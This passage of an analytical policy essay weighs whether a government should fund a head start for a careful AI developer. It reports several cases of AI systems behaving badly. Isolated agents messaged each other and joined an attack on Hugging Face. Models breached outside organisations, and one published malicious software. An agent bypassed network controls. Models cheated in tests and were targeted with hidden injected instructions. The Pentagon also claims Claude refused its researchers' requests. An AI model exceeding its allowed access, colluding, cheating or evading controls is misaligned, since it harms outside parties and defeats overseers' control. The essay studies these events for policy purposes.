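| Anthropic | C+, first | A comparatively detailed framework; good tests for scheming and autonomous research; transparency | A return to its pause commitment; numerical thresholds; stronger safeguards on military use |
| OpenAI | C, second | Strong outside testing; broad risk assessment; regular reports on misuse | An end to leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group; risk checks before internal use |
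| Google DeepMind | C, third | A framework that now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use; watermarking | Clarity about who can halt a deployment; an independent audit; a return to pause commitments |
| Meta | Fourth | More detailed threat modelling; rewards for reporting flaws that could lead to catastrophe | Better protection for whistleblowers; audits of its framework |
| xAI | F, seventh | Nothing | A substantial safety team; a link between test results and decisions to deploy |

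DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. The panel asked both, along with Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, to publish a full safety framework, so a designer can learn something from a missing framework.

The grades are reasonable evidence that the bottom companies do less than the top ones, but much weaker evidence for choosing among the top ones. If all seven reviewers count equally, three could put OpenAI ahead by marking Anthropic one letter lower. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed. In existential safety, the domain closest to the purpose of a head start, no company got higher than a C−, and most got a D or lower. The order also changes quickly. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

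Attaching money to the grades would create another problem. The institute lists ways each company could raise its future score "with relatively modest effort". This advice is useful for improving practice across the industry, but if the score decided who received $66 billion, it would show companies how to appear committed to safety without doing much. The reviewers already think that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how those companies behave, and they criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

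Persuasive words help a developer less when its models are tested, but which developer does best depends on the test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of cases, against 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When attackers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading, two other Google models resisted best, with Anthropic's close behind. Someone designing a head start could therefore justify choosing OpenAI or Google by picking the test that favours it, and neither test measures what a company would do with a year's lead.

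### Conduct when something goes wrong

The index's evidence ended before OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed or confirmed in the summer of 2026 that their models had entered outside systems without authorisation during tests.

OpenAI's case was the largest. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.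 One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A designer who required a clean record would therefore have to rule out all four developers. Judging developers by their number of incidents would also be a mistake, because a company that monitors its models closely finds more of them. If a reported breach disqualified a company from support, the designer would reward companies that looked less hard or didn't report what they found.

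How a company finds out about an incident, and how soon it tells others, is more useful evidence. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July. Anthropic publicly disclosed its breaches about three months after the earliest one. Neither record suggests that the company was closely monitoring its most capable models, though both companies eventually published what had happened.

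### A promise that did not last

Even if the designer could identify the most careful developer today, it would still need to know how that developer would behave once ahead. A company gives up nothing when it promises to slow down, but it may lose first place if it keeps the promise. OpenAI's 2026 principles omit its earlier promise to step aside for a careful rival, and Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years.

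The original RSP defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, but the policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment.

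Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what other developers do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public Roadmap of safety goals that it calls nonbinding.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that a company that paused alone could lose its lead to less responsible developers and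 its ability to do safety research. It added that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

The last of these reasons matters to anyone designing a strict contract, because a heavier penalty for crossing a line gives the developer a stronger incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

Some critics think Anthropic broke its word. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version at Anthropic, had already answered this kind of complaint in the piece itself, where he pointed to the exceptions in earlier versions but accepted that the policy had been easy to read as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders had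 stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It did not promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for those goals, though it could have.

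The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some companies had made such pledges depend on what competitors do.

Under Anthropic's new policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company will adopt stronger safeguards if others do so or if it has a clear lead. This is the most interesting part of the policy for a supporter of head starts, because it is close to a promise to use a lead for safety. A designer could test it by giving Anthropic a clear lead, but would learn whether the safeguards follow only afterward. Anthropic would decide whether the lead was clear, and a company worried about its rivals can nearly always judge its lead too small. It can also rewrite the policy, which had reached Version 3.4 by July.

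### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work later in the year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some training of its latest models. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent bypassed network controls, it paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

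These pauses are better evidence than a written policy because a developer gives something up by pausing. A two-week pause uses up half of a one-month lead. The pauses also count against relying on policies to predict behaviour, since both companies paused after weakening their pledges to do so.

However, each pause followed an incident that the company had to contain anyway. A developer that cared only about its business might also stop training a model that had just attacked another company. The designer wants to know whether a developer would pause over a risk that has not yet embarrassed it when a rival is a month behind, and the events of 2026 provide little evidence on that.

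### Paying in stages and taking the money back

If the designer cannot trust the developer's promise, it can try to make the developer worse off for breaking it. One way is to pay in stages and stop paying if the developer breaks its word.

Suppose the designer pays $66 billion in 12 monthly instalments of $5.5 billion, and the developer could gain $10 billion by dropping its safety work. While at least two instalments remain, the developer has at least $11 billion to lose, so it keeps its promise. When only one remains, it gains by breaking it. The threat of withholding payment therefore stops working just as the lead is largest and the models are most powerful. Saving more of the money for the final payment would help, but the developer would have less to spend while building its lead.

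Giving the head start in stages causes another difficulty. The early instalments create only a small advantage, and in Jensen and colleagues' model a small discount often makes a disaster more likely. A designer who stopped halfway because the developer broke its promises might leave the race more dangerous than it was at the start.

A rich developer may also be able to replace a missing instalment. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is more than the whole grant in this example. The listing also gave the company public shareholders, who may not want it to use a lead to be more cautious.

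Clawback, the right to recover a grant after a breach, means the developer can still lose the grant after the last payment. It works for cash and for access to chips that the designer still owns, because the designer can switch that access off. Clawback can't undo the benefit of compute the developer has already used, because the trained model and the knowledge behind it remain.

The designer might also be reluctant to take away the favoured developer's compute. If the developer has broken its promise but is still more careful than the company in second place, doing so would give the lead to the less careful company. The developer can work this out too, and will expect forgiveness. A court case would add delay. When Anthropic challenged a Pentagon decision against it in 2026, the litigation was still going on more than eight months after the formal decision. That is longer than most estimates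 of the leads among American developers.

### Auditing a share of compute

The designer could instead require the developer to spend a fixed share of its compute on safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposed for every company. An auditor could measure compute use more easily than good intentions, but would need the developer's internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, though the company may share such information with evaluators.

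A fixed share also does not slow the developer down. If the favoured company has four million chips and uses 25 per cent of them for safety, it passes its audit and still has three million left for building and selling more capable systems. A rival with one million chips that uses 5 per cent for safety has 950,000 left, less than a third as many. If the designer wants the developer to use its lead for safety, the audit also has to cover the pace of capability research.

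### Evaluators inside the company

All these remedies depend on someone finding out what the developer is doing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six large technology companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, also signed a White House accord that provides for independent evaluation.

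Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them.

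Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

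A month before the publication terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. He wrote that METR had too few staff and that some of them had close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR had acknowledged. He also objected to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. The terms meet part of this criticism, since a withdrawal would now be conspicuous, but they give METR no power to stop anything.

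A designer could give evaluators that power by choosing and paying them itself, making their access a condition of the grant, and releasing each instalment only after they report. This seems the most promising combination of the remedies, and it would mostly remove the worry that developers choose their own evaluators. It would not remove the ambiguity that Anthropic ran into with its thresholds. If evaluators cannot determine whether a model is dangerous, they cannot tell the designer whether the developer has been careful enough, and with billions of dollars at stake, the developer would dispute every doubtful case.

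### When the designer wants something else

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer wants safety and struggles to find a developer that wants it too. Governments have other aims, and in 2026 one of the developers with a claim to being careful had a long dispute with its own government.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to Desmarais, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within a day. The timing does not show that OpenAI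 accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth then formally determined, on 3 March, that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. His department ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

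Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under a law that defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Lin found that a company that openly enforced the limits in its contract did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

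The Pentagon won the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. They had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

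The Pentagon's case is about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the examples the department gave: Claude had turned down questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. An elected government may reasonably not want a private supplier to decide which lawful operations it can carry out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a broader complaint on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two limits that Anthropic describes.

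Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views on AI safety, and that the court has stretched a law about hostile foreign suppliers to cover any contractor. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties supported it in a brief, arguing that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon. On 18 November, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government saw no legal question important enough for a rehearing. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's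 Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon's ban stands, though it does not cover the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic's refusal is a hard signal to fake. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the refusal mainly shows that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep limits on how customers use its models. In the same week, it dropped its pledge to pause, citing competition. A designer worried about a catastrophic accident would have to decide which decision better predicts what Anthropic would do with a lead, and could make a case for either.

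The dispute also shows how a government could use a head start to weaken the caution it was meant to reward. Anthropic was able to refuse partly because the contract was small compared with the rest of its business. Support worth $66 billion would be 330 times as large as that contract, and a developer that depended on it for its lead would find it much harder to keep a safeguard that the government wanted removed.

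## How the developers left behind may react

A grant large enough to make one developer dependent on the state will also change how its rivals behave. The head-start policy is based on the assumption that they will slow down, but they could respond in other ways.

| Response | More likely if |
|---|---|
| Leave the race | The rival is short of money, or coming second is worth little |
| Keep going | The prize is large and the leader could still lose it |
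| Cut corners to catch up | The gap is small enough to close and the rival has little to lose |
| Copy the leader | The leader sells access to its best models or publishes its methods |
| Find another sponsor | An investor, a cloud company or another government wants a competitor to the leader |
| Try to reverse the favour | The favour depends on one official, a disputed law or the next election |

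Supporters of the policy hope that rivals will drop out, and Gan gives a reason to want this. In his scenario, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 per cent when there are two equal developers instead of three, because each has fewer competitors to take business from and puts less compute into making its models more capable. However, he assumes that the remaining developers are evenly matched and that neither acquires the chips of the one that left, which in practice would probably go to the highest bidder.

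A new sponsor could cancel the advantage and leave the race more intense than before. In both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, halving the price of effort for two equal developers doubles their total effort. If the government halved the price for one developer and a cloud company did the same for an equal rival, the two sponsors would have paid for a race twice as intense, with neither developer ahead. Several cloud companies already own parts of AI developers, so such sponsors exist.

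A rival could lobby to reverse the policy, which would cost little compared with the business it stands to lose. If the favour costs it $10 billion in lost business, $100 million of lobbying pays for itself by raising the chance of reversal by one percentage point. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics already warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent companies and their profits, and the rival could use that argument. It could also go to court, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon excluded it. A rival that expects to win in court, or expects the next government to drop the policy, has a good reason to stay in the race until then.

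### How much a year's lead takes from rivals

Gan's model suggests that many rivals would keep going, because a lead takes away only part of what they can win. Each month of lead raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. With a year's lead over two otherwise equal rivals, the leader has a 55 per cent chance of the main prize, but each rival still has a 22 per cent chance, down from 33.

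The rivals also keep whatever their businesses are worth without the prize. Gan sets the prize at three times that amount. On those numbers, a rival that falls a year behind keeps about 84 per cent of its expected value, before allowing for delay or disaster. Falling behind also hardly changes its reward for speeding up. By Gan's formula, arriving a month earlier improves its prospects by about 2.3 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent when all three developers were level. In a race that lasts 18 months at full speed, the leader would need to be more than three years ahead to cut each rival's chance of winning to 5 per cent.

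Gan calculated the figure of 2.5 rather than measuring it in a market. He assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to choose that share. The result depends on how dangerous he assumes the race to be, because developers facing greater danger need a stronger reward to race at the same speed. His main case has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, but he also reports one with 25 per cent. If his formula is applied to that case, a year's lead multiplies the leader's odds of winning by only about 1.12, which raises its chance from 33 to 36 per cent. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, though a purchased lead looks even less discouraging to rivals in the lower-risk case.

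### When the leader slows down alone

Under the policy, the favoured developer should use its lead to work on safety, which probably means slowing down at some point. Gan examines what happens when one of three evenly matched developers slows down alone. All three start with half their compute in capability research. One then commits to a lower share, and the other two choose their best response. The last column of the table shows an estimate, based on his formula for arrival times, of how far the slower developer would fall behind.

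| Slower developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one slows | Risk if a rule binds all three | Slower developer arrives later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 10 months |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14 months |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 49 months |

When one developer holds back, its rivals also slow down a little, although the common fear is that they would speed up to take advantage. Its restraint still achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of the risk reduction that a shared rule would.

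The last column gives a rough idea of what a one-year head start could allow. A developer with such a lead could cut its research share to 10 per cent and still arrive slightly ahead of its rivals, which would lower the risk from 75 to about 68 per cent if they responded as in the table. If it cut the share to 5 per cent, it would lose first place. These calculations describe an invented race in which Gan holds safety research at 5 per cent of compute throughout, so the compute that the slower developer frees goes to its customers. A careful developer would surely move some of it to safety, which should reduce the risk further.

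The rivals' mild response also depends on the size of the prize. When one developer slows, the others become more likely to win. That brings their chances closer to even, where each extra month of speed changes the odds most. But it also raises their expected wealth, so the same improvement in their odds matters less to them. For small changes, this second effect outweighs the first only if the prize is more than three times what each developer has anyway when there are three developers, or more than eight times when there are four. Below those levels, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. The prize in Gan's main case is exactly at the threshold for three developers.

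In his model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole race, so none can change its plans after seeing the leader slow down. He says the results could change if developers could observe leads and use more flexible strategies.

### An experiment on falling behind

Models assume that companies calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

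In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

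A player who won or tied risked a setback that took away all their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60 per cent, but from the second round on, the 90 per cent group chose it 56.4 per cent of the time and the 60 per cent group 55.8 per cent. They also expected players' willingness to gamble in a separate task to predict their choices, but it did not. Players in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

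In a nine-round game with a 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 7 on average. Players in that group still chose Unsafe more often than Safe. Competition may explain this, or players may have been confused about the rules, although everyone had passed a comprehension test.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned before seeing the data. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent in one version of the analysis and 21 per cent in another. Only the first result is statistically significant by the usual standard, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113 for the other). But after a player had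 chosen Unsafe, being ahead was estimated to make them slightly more likely to choose it again.

The opponent's last move predicted behaviour much better. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If companies behave similarly, the favoured developer's visible conduct may affect its rivals more than the size of its lead. A careful leader might make them more careful, and a leader that cuts corners would give them a reason to do the same.

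Even this is a weak basis for predicting what companies would do. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds, and each could see what the other had chosen in every round. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The rules also made Unsafe attractive to anyone who expected to lose, because it paid 1.4 units more than Safe in each round and a loser faced no setback. A company close to bankruptcy may be in a similar position, but a rich company in second place is not.

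Most importantly for the head-start policy, no player started ahead. Players fell behind because of their own and their opponents' choices, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the habits that put a player there. A better test would give a randomly chosen player two free steps at the start and compare the opponent's choices with those made in games where the players start level.

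### Why a moderate gap can be the most dangerous

Stafford and colleagues use a model to explain why a follower not far behind a hostile leader may gamble on a risky technology. In the model, each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, so the follower may catch up or overtake the leader. A state can wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it knows how to handle, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version makes the state more likely to win the race, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

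Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level can win without cheating, so they have little reason to risk getting caught. A runner far behind cannot win even by cheating, and gives up. A runner moderately far behind can win only by cheating, and may do so if losing to that opponent would be bad enough. For example, Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but they think Russia might.

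The favoured developer may not stay careful either, because if it expects a rival to gamble, it has a reason to use its own system first.

In the model, greater hostility never lowers the risk of disaster, while the effects of most other factors depend on the circumstances. For AI companies, hostility would mean how bad each thinks a rival's victory would be. If the result carries over from states to companies, whoever designs the head start should consider which developer the others would least mind losing to, as well as which is the most careful. A developer that its competitors regard as dangerous or hypocritical would be a poor choice, even if they were wrong about it.

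Better safety knowledge can also encourage followers to take more risk. Stafford and colleagues find that making a risky technology somewhat safer can tempt a state to use it sooner or to choose a more powerful version. Gan finds a weaker form of the same response. In his scenario, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the developers kept to their original speed. Because they race faster in response, it falls only to 66 per cent. A favoured developer that shared its safety discoveries would probably still make the race safer in this scenario, but by less than if the developers did not speed up.

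### Waiting for the other to stop

Some rivals might prefer to stop but refuse to stop first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, an August 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models this problem with two identical firms that start from the same position.

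Each firm keeps developing until it decides to stop for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Continued development risks a disaster that would end all profits, and the risk disappears only when both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and do the same.

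If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival until the rival notices. Each firm therefore prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, stopping together is by far the best outcome for a firm, and stopping alone is the worst. If we take the example's unit of time to be a year, a disaster comes after one year of further development on average. If both firms stop now, each has a business worth 10 years of current profits. If neither ever stops, each business is worth about 1.2 years of profits. If one firm stops and its rival never does, the firm that stops has a business worth 0.7 years of profits.

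Whether a firm stops first depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to follow. If news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the rival, the paper's formulas imply that stopping first is worthwhile when the firm puts the chance of a response at 17 per cent or more. If news takes a month, a chance of about 5 per cent is enough. These thresholds are low because continuing is so dangerous in the example. If the risk of disaster were smaller, a firm would need to be more confident that its rival would follow.

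Faster news makes it harder to get firms to stop on the same day, because each can keep working a little longer, check that its rival has really stopped, and lose almost nothing by the delay. In the same example, the trust needed for a simultaneous stop rises from 9 per cent when news takes two years to 52 per cent when it takes a month. A government that wanted rivals to follow a favoured developer's lead would therefore do better to have that developer stop first and prove it quickly than to announce a common date.

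The model assumes that the firms start level, so it cannot be used to predict how a rival would respond to a leader already a year ahead. A lead might help, since only the most advanced technology creates risk in this model. If the leader stopped, there would be no danger until the follower overtook it, and the leader could use that time to prove it had stopped. But the follower would have little reason to stop before it caught up.

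Fudenberg and Koh's later paper does allow one firm to lead. In one example, the leader slows down but its rival never does, and the leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced. A designer could compensate the leader for a loss that small, so persuading the leader to wait might be easier than persuading the follower to stop. However, if the gap between capability and safety is already large, the leader keeps racing rather than let its rival catch up.

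### Rivals beyond the designer's reach

A government can reward or regulate its own companies, but it has much less influence over foreign developers. If China is four to eight months behind, as the AI Futures Project estimated, an American company could be a year ahead of its domestic rivals but only six months ahead of a Chinese one. The American company could then pause for only six months before the Chinese one caught up.

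The project's longer estimate is that China would take about a year to catch up. This assumes that American companies halt and leave Chinese developers nothing new to copy. If only the favoured developer paused, a Chinese company could keep learning from the other American companies.

Open models spread capability in a similar way. A rival that falls behind can build on the best open model instead of its own. It might also publish its own model. If it no longer expects to earn much by selling access, it loses less by giving the model away, and doing so may weaken the leader's business. If the other developers have enough chips to run and improve the best open model, the favoured developer's lead over them can be no longer than its lead over that model.

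Copying can therefore waste much of the money spent on a lead. If the government pays $66 billion for a one-year lead in compute, at the prices assumed earlier, but rivals can reproduce each of the favoured developer's advances after six months, the lead is only six months long. Without copying, a six-month lead would have cost about $22 billion, because the developer would have needed twice its rivals' compute rather than four times as much.

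In Gan's model, copying can also slow developers down. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would add to the danger of everyone's systems. The developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. They would do so because nobody has a lead, which is the opposite of the head-start strategy. Gan acknowledges that in practice, delays and private research would bring back part of the reward for speed. He also leaves out foreign developers, who could use the published findings without publishing their own.

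The favoured developer could protect its lead by keeping its best models inside the company. It would then lose the revenue from selling them and become more dependent on its sponsor. Its rivals would also find it harder to tell whether it had slowed down, which they would want to know before slowing down themselves.

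## How a lead can harden into a monopoly

Copying by rivals may erode the favoured developer's lead before the designer has to act. If it doesn't, the policy depends on its fifth claim, that the designer can end the advantage. The designer can cancel a subsidy with one decision, but the developer keeps the customers, staff and models it gained while the subsidy lasted, and these may be enough to keep it ahead.

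### Revenue and compute

A better model earns more revenue, which buys more compute to train a still better model. Whether this loop preserves a lead depends on how strongly revenue responds to compute. Suppose a subsidy gives the favoured developer four times its rival's compute and then ends, so that each company buys its next round of compute with its own revenue. If four times the compute brings in only twice the revenue, the compute ratio falls from 4 to 2, then to 1.4 and 1.2, and the lead soon fades. If it brings in eight times the revenue, the ratio rises to 8 and then to about 23, and the subsidy has ended too late to prevent a monopoly.

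It is unclear which case is closer to AI. Developers can buy compute with investors' money as well as revenue, and OpenAI has bought huge amounts while its revenue was relatively small. A rival with patient investors can therefore keep up while earning less. But if investors decide that the leader has won, they may stop funding its rivals before low revenue alone would have forced those rivals out.

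The rising cost of frontier models also limits how many developers can survive. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) argue that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, write in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* that a second project has a reason to enter as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of one project.

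If total revenue is $100 billion and each developer's project costs $40 billion, two developers with equal shares can each make a profit of $10 billion. But if a head start has given one of them 70 per cent of the customers, the other earns only $30 billion and cannot cover its costs, which leaves one developer in a market that could have supported two.

### Users, data and switching

Users also help a developer improve its model, because their prompts and corrections show where it fails. The developer trains the model on them, and the better model attracts more users. Choi and colleagues cite reports by competition authorities in Portugal and the UK that describe this loop. The Portuguese authority emphasized the role of unusual requests, which a developer can hardly anticipate without many users.

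These reports are good evidence that the loop exists, but they don't show that it is strong enough to protect a leader. Choi and colleagues also cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the loop may be weak where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping.

Customers may also find it harder to leave over time. A company can easily send its questions to a different model, but an AI agent that has learned its staff's habits and connects to its other software is harder to replace. The difficulty of switching probably matters more for agents than for chatbots, so evidence from the chatbot market may understate it.

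### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer with better models than its rivals can use them to build the next generation faster. There is solid evidence that AI now does part of this work. Google, for example, reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. The idea that this lets one developer pull away from the rest is still conjecture. Some writers describe one-month gaps between American companies, which suggests that it had not happened by early 2026.

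Faster research increases how much progress a lead represents, though it does not by itself make the lead longer. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one a month behind the other. The follower also reaches the milestones that speed up research a month later, so it stays a month behind. But if AI has made research ten times faster, that month contains ten months of progress at the old pace.

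The leader's systems could then be far better than the follower's, which would help it win customers or, in the worst case, attack its rivals. For the follower to also fall further behind in time, the leader needs something that the follower will lack when it reaches the same point, such as more compute. Karnofsky's suggestion that a small lead could compound into a large one therefore depends on feedback loops involving money and customers as well as research.

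### Staff and the state

Researchers may want to work where the best models and the most compute are, and a subsidised developer can pay them more. But people also leave leading companies to start rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because, according to Choi and colleagues, they were dissatisfied with how OpenAI handled safety. If a favoured developer disappointed its most careful staff, they might likewise leave and start a competitor.

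A government can also come to depend on its supplier. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, it had contracts with three other frontier developers. The choice would have been much harder if none of Anthropic's rivals had been comparable, which is the situation a successful head start would create.

### Why fewer developers might be safer

Some economists think competition itself is the danger. If they are right, a designer might accept a monopoly for the sake of safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of what they call doom. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Having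 fewer developers is also better in Gan's model.

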